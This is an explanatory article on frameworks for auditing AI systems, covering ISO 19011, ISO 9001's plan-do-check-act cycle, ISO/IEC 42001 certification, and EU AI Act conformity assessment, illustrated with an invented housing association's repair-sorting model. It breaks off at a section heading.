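# Process frameworks for auditing the trustworthiness of AI systems

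## Audits, trustworthiness and the plan-do-check-act cycle

An audit of an AI system is a systematic, documented examination of evidence to decide how far the system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. Companies commission audits to find faults before their customers do, and regulators use them to check compliance with the law. Auditing is one part of assurance, the wider activity of giving people justified confidence in a system. Assurance also includes testing, certification and monitoring. A process framework is the written procedure for an audit, setting out what the auditors examine, in what order, against which criteria, and what happens to their findings.

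Most procedures for auditing AI borrow from older kinds of auditing. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Early financial auditors examined past transactions. In the 1980s, auditors also began to examine the processes that produce errors and to advise managers on them. Safety auditors likewise study the organisation more than the machine, because most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling, and few come from broken parts. Social scientists use audit studies as experiments, in which they send out matched applications and compare the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that fictitious CVs with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than similar CVs with black-sounding names. AI auditors have inherited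 both methods, and they inspect organisations as well as run experiments on their behaviour.

### The parts of an audit

An invented example helps explain the vocabulary. A housing association uses a machine-learning model to sort tenants' repair messages into urgent and routine queues. Its managers allow the model to send at most 2 in 100 urgent messages to the routine queue, and this limit applies separately to messages from tenants who write in a second language.

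The usual definitions come from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that is better known as ISO 19011. Audit criteria are the requirements against which auditors compare evidence. They can be laws, contracts, policies or technical standards, and here they include the 2-in-100 limit. Audit evidence is any record, statement of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and that someone can verify. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria.

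Suppose staff read old messages by hand and find 1,000 urgent ones, 900 from first-language writers and 100 from second-language writers. The model misfiled 9 from each group. Its overall miss rate is 1.8 per cent, which is within the limit, but its miss rate for second-language writers is 9 per cent. That finding is a nonconformity, ISO's term for a failure to meet a requirement. If the requirement is a law, auditors call the failure non-compliance.

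The final draft of ISO 9001, *Quality management systems* (2026), defines corrective action as action that removes the cause of a nonconformity and prevents its recurrence. Moving the 18 misfiled messages to the urgent queue would help the tenants who sent them but would not remove the cause. If the cause is a training set with too few second-language messages, the corrective action is to collect more of them and retrain the model. Someone then has to repeat the test, because the new data may not help.

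Auditors work from samples because their time and money are limited, and the size of the sample matters a good deal with statistical systems. If the staff had checked only 100 urgent messages and found no errors, the true miss rate could still have been about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would have breached the limit.

ISO also classifies audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or hires someone else to do it. A customer or other interested party carries out a second-party audit; for example, the housing association might audit the firm that supplied its model. Independent bodies, mainly certification firms and public authorities, carry out third-party audits.

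People's trust in an audit depends partly on who carries it out. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. Auditors can be independent to different degrees, though. ISO says they should be independent of the activity they examine "wherever practicable", and it accepts having no responsibility for that activity as a sign of independence. An employee of the housing association who had no hand in the model could therefore audit it, though tenants might prefer an outside auditor.

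### Process audits and technology-oriented audits

An auditor could feed test messages into the repair model and see which queue they are sent to. The auditor could also ask how the association chose its training data, who approved the launch, and who reads the complaints. Mökander calls the tests a technology-oriented audit, which examines a system's properties and behaviour, and the questions a process-oriented audit, which examines how an organisation governs its work.

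Technology-oriented audits grew out of the social scientists' experiments and, like them, have the great advantage that the auditor may not need the developer's permission. Journalists at ProPublica showed this in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The formula was secret, but the journalists could compare its scores with what defendants later did. As Verma and colleagues recount, they found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk about twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer disputed the charge of bias. Such evidence is well suited to exposing discrimination, but inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether the cause lies in the data, the design or the way people use the scores.

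Process audits can find the cause of a system's faults. The auditor looks at how a provider trains its staff, assembles datasets, tests a system before deployment and monitors it afterwards, and may find that nobody ever checked the training data for gaps. This depends on the provider opening its records. Process audits also give only indirect evidence of how a system performs, since the housing association could follow every one of its procedures and still run a model that misfiles burst pipes.

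Mökander regards the two approaches as compatible and argues that tests of inputs and outputs belong inside broader procedures. The repair case supports this, because a test revealed the 9 per cent miss rate but only the records of the training data could explain it. In both approaches, auditors can apply the same range of criteria, from technical benchmarks to legal rules and ethical principles, and can combine them all in one audit.

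### What trustworthiness means

For AI systems, the criteria usually come from the idea of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary issued jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders include people who never chose the system, such as the tenants. The word "verifiable" excludes a system that performs well but leaves no evidence of it. Trustworthiness also differs from trust, which is an attitude and may not match how good the system is.

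Auditors cannot test "expectations" directly, so they divide them into dimensions. The best-known division in Europe is the set of seven requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission. The table pairs each requirement with a criterion and a test that might suit the repair model.

| Requirement | Possible criterion | Possible test |
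| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | A dispatcher can move any message to the other queue | Watch dispatchers at work and count how often they overrule the model |
| Technical robustness and safety | Typing errors raise the miss rate by at most one percentage point | Add errors to old messages and run them again |
| Privacy and data governance | The training data contain no names or telephone numbers | Search the dataset |
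| Transparency | Tenants know that software sorts their messages | Read the web form and ask some tenants |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The 2-in-100 limit holds for each language group | Compare miss rates by group |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use per message stays under a set figure | Check the provider's meter readings |
| Accountability | A named manager answers for misfiled messages | Follow one complaint from start to finish |

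These tests have almost nothing in common, and success on one is no evidence of success on another. Some dimensions cannot be measured numerically. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, sorts the principles of trustworthy AI into technical ones such as robustness, socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability, and proposes metrics for only the first two groups. An auditor has to read documents and talk to people to learn whether anyone is accountable for a system's mistakes, which is one reason a technology-oriented audit cannot cover all of trustworthiness. Dimensions can also conflict. More openness about training data may mean less privacy for the people in it, and someone has to decide how much of each is enough before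 an auditor can test for either.

Combining the dimensions into a single score is risky because good results on capability could hide weak safety. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores eight dimensions, including capability, oversight and efficiency, from 0 to 4 and reports the scores side by side. Certain failures also override other results. For example, a system whose rate of unsafe actions reaches 20 per cent gets 0 for safety, however well it does on the remaining safety tests. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and the framework still needs trials across real deployments. But the repair model illustrates the risk of relying on averages, since it passes on its average of 1.8 per cent while failing one group of tenants badly.

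### The plan-do-check-act cycle

An audit finds faults at one point in time, so most organisations rely on an idea from manufacturing to turn its findings into lasting improvement. Walter Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued in a 1939 book that specification, production and inspection should form a circle, because what inspectors learn should change the next specification. W. Edwards Deming, who edited the book, lectured on quality control to Japanese engineers and managers in 1950, and the Japanese turned the idea into the four steps of plan, do, check and act (PDCA). Deming later preferred "study" to "check", because the point was to learn from the results and not just inspect them.

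ISO 9001 brought the cycle to companies around the world. ISO first published the standard in 1987, and its 2000 revision introduced the process approach, which treats an organisation's work as a set of linked processes that managers can run and improve with PDCA. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* reports that over one million organisations in 189 countries use the standard. The 2026 edition replaces the 2015 edition and keeps the cycle. LRQA, a certification firm, expects organisations to have until about September 2029 to move to the new edition.

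ISO 9001 sets requirements for a quality management system (QMS). A management system consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to pursue set objectives. In a QMS, the objective is that products consistently meet requirements. The standard's main clauses cover, in order, the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Their requirements are generic, so a bakery and a software firm can use the same text. ISO describes them as complementary to the requirements for the product itself. ISO 9001 therefore does not set a limit such as 2 in 100, which the organisation, its customers or the law must supply.

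In the repair case the four steps look like this.

- Plan. The association sets the limit, names a manager who will answer for it, and sets aside money for testing. It lists what could go wrong, with a gas leak in the routine queue at the top.
- Do. It trains the model on three years of messages and puts it to work, with dispatchers able to overrule it.
- Check. Each quarter, staff read a sample by hand, compute the miss rate for each language group and report to the managers. This is where the 9 per cent comes to light.
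- Act. The managers order new training data and a retrained model. Until it is ready, a dispatcher reads all second-language messages.

The association bases its next plan on what it has learned, and might add a rule that the mix of languages in the training data must match the mix among tenants. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, follows the same cycle.

### The audit programme and its place in the cycle

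Organisations with a management system audit repeatedly, and ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), gives guidance on organising these audits. The current edition, the fourth, replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026. Its main changes concern remote auditing, including audits of "virtual locations" where staff work online. It defines an audit programme as the arrangements for one or more audits over a given period and for a given purpose. The period is usually one year and at most three, according to Quality Austria's *New Impulses for the Audit* (2018), and a small organisation's programme may be a spreadsheet with a few lines.

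The programme runs through six stages:

1. Set objectives. The audit client, meaning whoever asks for the audits, decides what they are for, in the light of complaints, earlier nonconformities and the results of previous audits.
2. Plan. The programme's manager considers what could spoil the audits, such as too little time or auditors without the right skills, and then fixes scope, schedule, criteria, methods and staff. ISO advises giving priority to areas with higher inherent risk and weaker performance.
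3. Conduct. For each audit, the team contacts the auditee, checks that the audit is feasible and reads the documents. After an opening meeting it collects and verifies information, compares it with the criteria, and presents its conclusions at a closing meeting.
4. Report. The report covers findings and conclusions, along with serious obstacles and any disagreement between auditors and auditee that remains open.
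5. Follow up. Where the findings call for changes, the auditors check that the auditee has made them and that they worked.
6. Improve the programme. The manager reviews whether the audits met their objectives and changes the next round accordingly.

ISO presents this sequence as an application of plan-do-check-act, which causes much confusion because the organisation already runs a plan-do-check-act cycle for its ordinary work. In ISO 9001, internal audit is part of the clause on performance evaluation, between monitoring and management review, and the clause on improvement follows. The entire audit cycle, including its own planning and improvement, is therefore part of the "check" step of the management cycle.

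| Step | Management cycle: improving how the association sorts messages | Audit cycle: improving how it audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Set the limit and choose the data | Choose this year's audits and auditors |
| Do | Train and run the model | Carry out the audits and report |
| Check | Monitor, audit and review the results | Ask whether the audits met their objectives |
| Act | Correct the data and retrain | Audit more often, or add a linguist to the team |

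An auditor who reports the 9 per cent miss rate has done the job properly, but only the managers can change anything for the tenants, in the "act" step of their own cycle. A better audit programme does not by itself make a better model. An auditor who also designs the repair will be inspecting their own work at the follow-up. A regulator runs its audit programme outside the association, on its own timetable, but its findings enter the association's "check" step just as an internal auditor's do.

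### Why AI systems are harder to audit

ISO wrote these procedures for organisations of every kind, and they are difficult to apply to AI systems in several respects. One difficulty is defining an error. Levene and colleagues point out that a conventional program that sorts numbers has one correct output for each input, so any other output reveals a bug. A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from training data, and its developers measure its accuracy as a proportion of correct decisions. A single misfiled message is therefore not a nonconformity. The audit criterion has to state an error rate and the population to which it applies, and the auditor needs a sample large enough to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent.

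ISO notes that people often use the term "special process" for one whose output they cannot readily or economically validate. Welding is the textbook example, since fully testing a weld may destroy it, so manufacturers take extra care to control the materials, the equipment and the welder's skill. Training a model fits the description fairly well, which helps explain the appeal of process audits for AI. The analogy is imperfect, because engineers understand why a good welding procedure produces good welds far better than they understand how training produces a trustworthy model.

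Opacity is another obstacle. Large models are so complex that even their developers often cannot explain a given output, and companies also withhold information. Verma and colleagues describe proprietary language models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, developers who treat documentation as optional, and firms that invoke trade secrets. Better access would remove the obstacles that companies create, but the models would still be complex. Existing tools have not solved the problem either. Ojewale and co-authors, whom Verma and colleagues cite, interviewed 35 auditors and found plenty of tools for evaluating AI but too little support for holding anyone to account.

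Results can be hard to reproduce even when auditors have full access. ISO expects auditors who work independently in similar circumstances to reach similar conclusions. But Raza and colleagues explain that the same language model can score differently depending on whether the evaluator reads the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer or grades the text it generates. Generated text also varies with settings that control randomness, so auditors have to record those settings as part of the evidence. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, take more work to audit because an agent may take an unsafe step and still reach a correct final result.

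An audit finding holds for one version of a system under the conditions of the test, and both can change. A model can drift, meaning its performance falls as the world moves away from its training data. For example, a hard winter may bring messages about frozen pipes that the repair model was not trained on. Developers also retrain and replace models frequently, and some systems go on learning while in use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who wrote to it, began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016. New York City's law on hiring tools, as Mökander describes it, requires an independent bias audit no more than one year before use, but a vendor that retrains its tool every month could release a dozen versions in that time.

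### Five views of how to organise the audit

Audit designers disagree about how to address these difficulties. Some would audit the organisation, mainly using ISO/IEC 42001, because good management can outlast any version of a model. Others would examine one product before launch, while its developers can still change or abandon it, as in the five-stage procedure SMACTR. People with a background in IT governance favour a recurring cycle in which auditors return to the same systems and check earlier corrections. Another group prioritises independence and wants outsiders to make the assessment. Advocates of continuous assurance would build checks into the pipelines that train and deploy models, so that there is new evidence for each version.

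## Auditing the organisation under ISO/IEC 42001

A company that runs ten models and retrains each one every month releases 120 versions a year. Outside auditors could not examine them all in depth, and a report on the March versions would be out of date by June. The auditors could instead examine how the company decides whether a version is fit for release. If that procedure is sound and staff follow it, a single audit gives customers some confidence in all 120 versions and in next year's.

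This is the main reason to audit an organisation's management system. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that it was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both a large model developer and the housing association with the repair model could adopt it.

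### Why audit the management system

A fault in management often affects more than one system. Suppose the housing association also has one model that predicts rent arrears and another that ranks applicants for flats. If nobody checks training data for missing groups of people, these two may share the repair model's weakness, and one new rule could correct it in all three. An auditor who tested only the repair model would find its 9 per cent miss rate but would have no reason to look at the other two.

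Safety testing that depends on one or two enthusiasts may stop when they leave. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) therefore recommends making red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, part of the management system. The tests belong under the standard's clause on operation, the results go to internal auditors and managers under performance evaluation, and the repairs come under improvement. The review argues that red-teaming can then continue through changes of staff, supplier and product. This is plausible, although a management system can also preserve outdated tests.

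ISO/IEC 42001 is also practical to adopt because it has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. A company that already follows either one can reuse its document control, audit calendar, management reviews and supplier checks. Certification firms can keep their existing procedures, and a buyer can ask for a certificate in a tender, which is much easier than testing a supplier's model. Oracle, whose US company holds a certificate, argues that AI governance needs a repeatable management system because ad hoc checklists cannot keep up with changes in technology and regulation.

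However, such a general standard cannot specify how much risk is acceptable. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that the definition of high or unacceptable risk has to come from context, contracts or the law. The housing association could therefore set its limit at 10 missed urgent messages in 100 instead of 2. An auditor could object if the limit broke the law or contradicted the association's own risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure to compare it with. This kind of audit is most useful where an organisation already has demanding criteria from its customers or regulators and needs to show that it applies them consistently.

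### Clauses 4 to 10 and the PDCA cycle

Clauses 1 to 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover its scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. The standard has no diagram of the plan-do-check-act cycle, but Gueorguiev (2024), in *Research and Application of the PDCA Cycle in Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, assigns each clause to one of the four steps. He first identifies the core work as "do", then classes preparation for it as "plan", comparing the work with the plan as "check", and what follows as "act". The last column of the table gives examples of what an auditor might ask the housing association to produce.

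| Clause | PDCA step | What the organisation has to do | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4. Context | Plan | Decide which activities the management system covers and whose needs matter | A scope statement that names the repair model, and a list of interested parties that includes tenants |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The signed policy and the name of the manager who answers for misfiled messages |
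| 6. Planning | Plan | Define how to assess and treat risks, define how to assess impacts, and set objectives | The written procedures and the 2-in-100 limit |
| 7. Support | Do | Provide resources, competent staff, communication and documents | Training records for the dispatchers |
| 8. Operation | Do | Control the work and carry out the assessments | Completed assessments for each model |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Monitor results, audit internally and hold management reviews | Quarterly miss rates, audit reports and minutes |
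| 10. Improvement | Act | Correct nonconformities and improve the system | The order to retrain the model and the result of the repeat test |

Leadership could arguably go elsewhere. The diagram in ISO 9001:2015 puts it at the centre of the circle because managers have work to do in all four steps. The rest of the mapping is conventional.

Clause 6 requires the organisation to decide how it will carry out risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, and clause 8 requires it to carry them out. An auditor therefore needs both the procedure and completed assessments. Companies that buy template documents shortly before an audit tend to have only the procedure.

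Gueorguiev also classifies the individual requirements inside each clause. His method has three steps:

1. Find each sentence with the word "shall", which marks a requirement in ISO standards.
2. Count the verbs that follow it. Each verb is a separate requirement.
3. Assign each requirement to a step according to its verb. "Determine" and "plan" belong to "plan", "carry out", "perform" and "implement" to "do", "verify", "validate", "audit" and "monitor" to "check", and "improve" and "update" to "act".

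He then arranges the requirements in a flowchart, which an organisation can turn into a written procedure. One of his two published examples is clause 7.2, on competence. It requires an organisation to determine what skills its people need (plan), take action where they lack them (do), and evaluate whether the action worked (check). The clause has no verb for "act", so an organisation that copied it word for word would have no instructions for when a training course fails. The organisation has to add that step itself, using clause 10.

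The method is useful for finding gaps of this kind, but the verbs do not always show which step a requirement belongs to. Clause 9.2 requires an organisation to "plan, establish, implement and maintain" an audit programme. "Plan" and "implement" are easy to place, but "establish" and "maintain" could each go in more than one step. The clause as a whole belongs to "check", although an audit programme also has its own cycle. Gueorguiev concludes that his paper proves that PDCA applies to AI management systems, but there was little doubt of this because ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with standards that already used the cycle. He does not report testing the more interesting question of whether two people using his method would classify the requirements in the same way.

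### Annex A and the statement of applicability

The clauses require an organisation to treat its risks but do not prescribe how. Annex A lists possible measures, which ISO calls controls. ISMS.online, a compliance software firm, counts 38 controls in nine areas: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls.

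An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It first assesses its risks and chooses controls to treat them, from Annex A or elsewhere. It then compares its choice with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any necessary controls. Finally, it writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has included and excluded, with reasons. The housing association might exclude some development controls and rely more on supplier controls if it bought a finished model, but an auditor should not accept that exclusion if the association trained the model itself.

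This flexibility makes certificates hard to compare. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two companies can hold the same certificate with different controls, and only their statements of applicability show the difference. Customers may have to ask for these statements. 365agents, which sells AI voice agents, says in *ISO/IEC 42001* that it offers the certificate to anyone but puts the statement of applicability in a separate package for customers who need a deeper review.

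### One requirement through the whole cycle

In an AI system impact assessment, an organisation considers what a system could do to individuals, groups and society. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001 from ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on carrying out such an assessment for a single system. Organisations cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 42005, so a certifier looks at impact assessments only as part of the wider management system.

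The housing association first writes a procedure, as clause 6.1.4 requires. Under this procedure, before launching or significantly changing a model, the project team must list the people it could affect, describe how it could harm them, and send both to a senior manager for approval.

In January the team carries out its first assessment of the repair model under clause 8.4. It records that a misfiled gas leak could kill someone and that tenants who write in a second language may use words the model has rarely seen. These results go into the risk assessment and lead to the separate miss-rate limit for each language group. In June the team installs a new version that also reads photographs from tenants, but nobody repeats the clause 8.4 assessment.

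In September an employee from the finance department carries out an internal audit under clause 9.2. She picks five releases from the release log for all the association's models and asks for the assessment for each. The June release has none, so she records a nonconformity, citing the requirement to reassess after significant changes and the log entry that shows the change.

The association's top managers discuss the finding at their October review, under clause 9.3, together with complaints from tenants and the latest miss rates. They switch off the photograph feature and pay for staff time, neither of which the auditor could do.

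The team then completes the missing assessment and finds that some photographs show children or medical equipment, which the association has no reason to keep. That deals with the June release, but Clause 10.2 also requires the association to look for the cause, which is an old release checklist that doesn't mention impact assessments. As a corrective action, the association changes the release software to block any version without an approved assessment. In December the auditor checks the next three releases. The managers also improve the plan for the next cycle by amending the original procedure, which had never defined a "significant change".

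It was easy to notice that the document was missing. If the team had completed the June assessment on time but overlooked the children in the photographs, an auditor from the finance department might well have accepted it. Finding that mistake requires understanding what image models do with personal data, and how far an auditor of management systems should second-guess the assessment is a matter of judgement.

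### The certification audit

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body to audit it. The general rules for the audit come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management systems. The International Accreditation Service (IAS), which checks and accredits certification bodies, summarises these rules in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021).

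The organisation first applies to a certifier, proposing a scope and describing its sites, processes, legal obligations and any outsourced work. It also has to name any consultant who helped with its management system, because a certifier should not audit its own advice. The certifier then decides whether it is competent to do the work, calculates how long the audit will take and draws up a three-year programme.

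Stage 1 is a readiness review. The auditors read the documents, confirm the scope, and check whether staff understand the standard and whether the organisation is already planning and performing internal audits and management reviews. They point out any weakness that could become a nonconformity in stage 2. If the weaknesses are serious, the certifier may postpone stage 2 to give the organisation time to resolve them, or may repeat part of stage 1.

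In stage 2 the auditors check whether the management system works in practice. They visit the organisation, interview people, watch them work and check records. The evidence covers performance against objectives, control of daily operations, internal audits and management's own part in the system. The auditors rely on samples throughout. Suppose a company has eight AI systems and one lacks an impact assessment. Auditors who pick three systems at random have a 3-in-8 chance of including that one. They can improve their chances by choosing the riskiest or newest systems, but the audit report must still carry a disclaimer about sampling.

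The auditors record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence for it, and discuss it with the client to make sure the facts are right. They must not suggest its cause or a solution, which the client has to work out. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. One missing assessment would probably be a minor nonconformity, but if none of the association's models had one, the nonconformity would be major. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can count as a major one, since they suggest that the procedure itself has failed.

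People who took no part in the audit decide whether to certify the organisation. Before they grant a certificate, the organisation must correct every major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the corrections. For minor nonconformities, an acceptable plan is enough. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

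The first three-year cycle begins with that decision. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision. These audits need not cover the whole system, but they always include internal audits, management reviews, complaints, earlier nonconformities and any changes. In the third year, the certifier carries out a recertification audit to assess the effectiveness of the system as a whole, and the organisation must correct any major nonconformity before the old certificate expires.

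Certifiers can also audit at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint or a major change. Because developers replace their models so often, these audits may matter more for AI than the annual ones, but they depend on the certifier hearing about the change. Certifiers must suspend the certificate of a client that refuses its surveillance audits. A suspension should rarely last more than six months, after which the certifier restores the certificate, withdraws it or removes the failing part from its scope.

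### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

A certifier could follow all of these rules with auditors who had never worked on a machine-learning system. To address this gap, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, which adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers that audit AI management systems. According to ISO (2025), accreditation bodies should also use it when they assess those certifiers. Auditors cannot yet have long experience in this field, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the newness of the market as the reason for setting specific competence criteria.

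ISO/IEC 42006 sets both generic and more specific technical requirements for competence, and certification staff must demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Outside specialists cannot fully substitute for competent staff. Under the general rules, as IAS summarises them, a technical expert may advise the team but may not act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany the expert. At least one person on the team therefore has to understand the expert's answer well enough to judge whether it meets a requirement.

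The other main addition in ISO/IEC 42006 is a binding annex on audit time for AI management systems, followed by nine pages of worked examples. Audit time matters because a certifier that competes on price has an incentive to offer a shorter audit, which means a smaller sample. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires certifiers to have a procedure for determining audit time and to record their justification. They must consider the client's size and complexity, its sites, its outsourced work and the risks of its products. Hours worked by technical experts and interpreters do not count towards the total. ISO/IEC 42006 also contains a certificate template, which may help with the differences in wording between certifiers.

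### Certificates held by AI developers

Several of the best-known certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certification in November 2024 (Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*). Anthropic announced its own in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced Microsoft's first certificate that March. Google also reports certification, and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified". The companies describe the scope of their certification quite differently.

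| Developer | Scope as the company describes it | Certifier the company names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe | None in Patil's post |
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system" | Schellman |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; separately, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind, for Copilot |
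| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | None on its certification page |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as an AI producer and provider | None on its security page |

Anthropic's announcement does not list any products. A later Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and links users of the free and personal plans to another page. Those users would have to read the certificate, available through Anthropic's Trust Center, to find out whether it covers their plans.

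OpenAI describes the broadest scope of the five but is less direct about certification. It says it "maintains" an AI management system under the standard, whereas for information security it says it maintains certifications. The badge implies that a certifier has examined the AI management system too. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) does little to clarify this, since it lists the status of eight enterprise products under three other audit programmes and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

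None of the five descriptions mentions models that a developer uses only within the company. The management systems may still cover such models, but the descriptions do not show whether a certifier examined the controls on an unreleased model.

Two of the companies have published the results of later audits. Patil reports that AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Microsoft announced a "recertification" of Copilot in 2026, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* quotes the company calling this an "annual proof point of continuous improvement". Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes the same event as a surveillance audit, held in March 2026, with no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement. "Surveillance audit" fits the rules better, since only a year had passed since the first certificate.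 Because a surveillance audit may cover only part of the system, a clean result is weaker evidence than a clean recertification would be.

A certificate can also cover products that run on other companies' models. A-LIGN (2025) certified Automation Anywhere, an automation software company, with a scope that includes its own models and third-party language models it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A-LIGN audited how Automation Anywhere manages its use of those models, which does not imply that anyone examined how their developers trained them. Likewise, Microsoft tells customers in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* that they can use Copilot's certificate in their own assessment but must hire an assessor for their own organisation and their Copilot setup.

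### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a certification body examined a sample of evidence and decided, on a given date, that an organisation's AI management system met the standard's requirements. The decision covers only the stated scope and the controls in the statement of applicability. If the certification body is accredited, another body has also checked its competence to make such decisions.

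Certifiers are careful about this in their own documents. The certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued to Google Cloud under ISO 9001, the quality standard, disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", citing the limits of sampling, and does not allow the holder to label products or services with it. Companies' announcements tend to be more positive. Anthropic describes its certificate as independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", which is fair if the reader notices that the certifier validated the framework and not the size of the remaining risks.

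A conforming management system also does not guarantee a good AI system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) notes, in discussing AI that controls physical machines, that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. The housing association could therefore hold a valid certificate in the same quarter that its model misfiled 9 per cent of urgent messages from second-language writers. The certificate would be in doubt if nobody had measured that rate, or if managers had seen it and done nothing.

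A certificate also does not establish that the organisation complies with the law. The auditors consider whether the management system can keep the organisation within its legal obligations, but according to IAS's summary, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) states that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act.

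## Quality management and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, combines an audit of the organisation with an assessment of the product. A company that wants to sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, which the Act calls a provider, must show that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and that the AI system meets a separate set of requirements. An organisation that uses the AI system is called a deployer. The procedure for showing that an AI system meets its requirements is called a conformity assessment.

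In the simplest procedure, internal control, the provider assesses itself. It has three steps, which Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces from the Act:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
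3. It verifies that the design and development process and the monitoring after launch are consistent with the technical documentation.

The third step connects the other two. Suppose the housing association's model for ranking applicants for flats comes with a report of tests on each age group. The association finds in the first step that it has a good procedure for such tests, and in the second that the reported results are good enough. The third step is the only one that requires it to check that its staff developed this model as the documents describe. But internal control is still mostly a review of documents, and it does not require anyone to repeat the tests.

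### Which systems are high-risk

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

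The association's repair model would probably fall outside both groups, since Annex III lists the dispatch of emergency services but not of repair workers. The flat-ranking model is more likely to fall within one of them. If the association allocates social housing on behalf of a city, the model helps to decide who receives an essential public service. The association would count as the provider even though it sells nothing. The draft European standard *prEN 18286* from CEN-CENELEC gives an in-house system for internal use as an example of a system that a provider puts into service.

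A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document that conclusion before launch, and authorities can ask to see it. Auditors should probably start with this decision, because a provider that gets it wrong may skip everything else.

### The quality management system in Article 17

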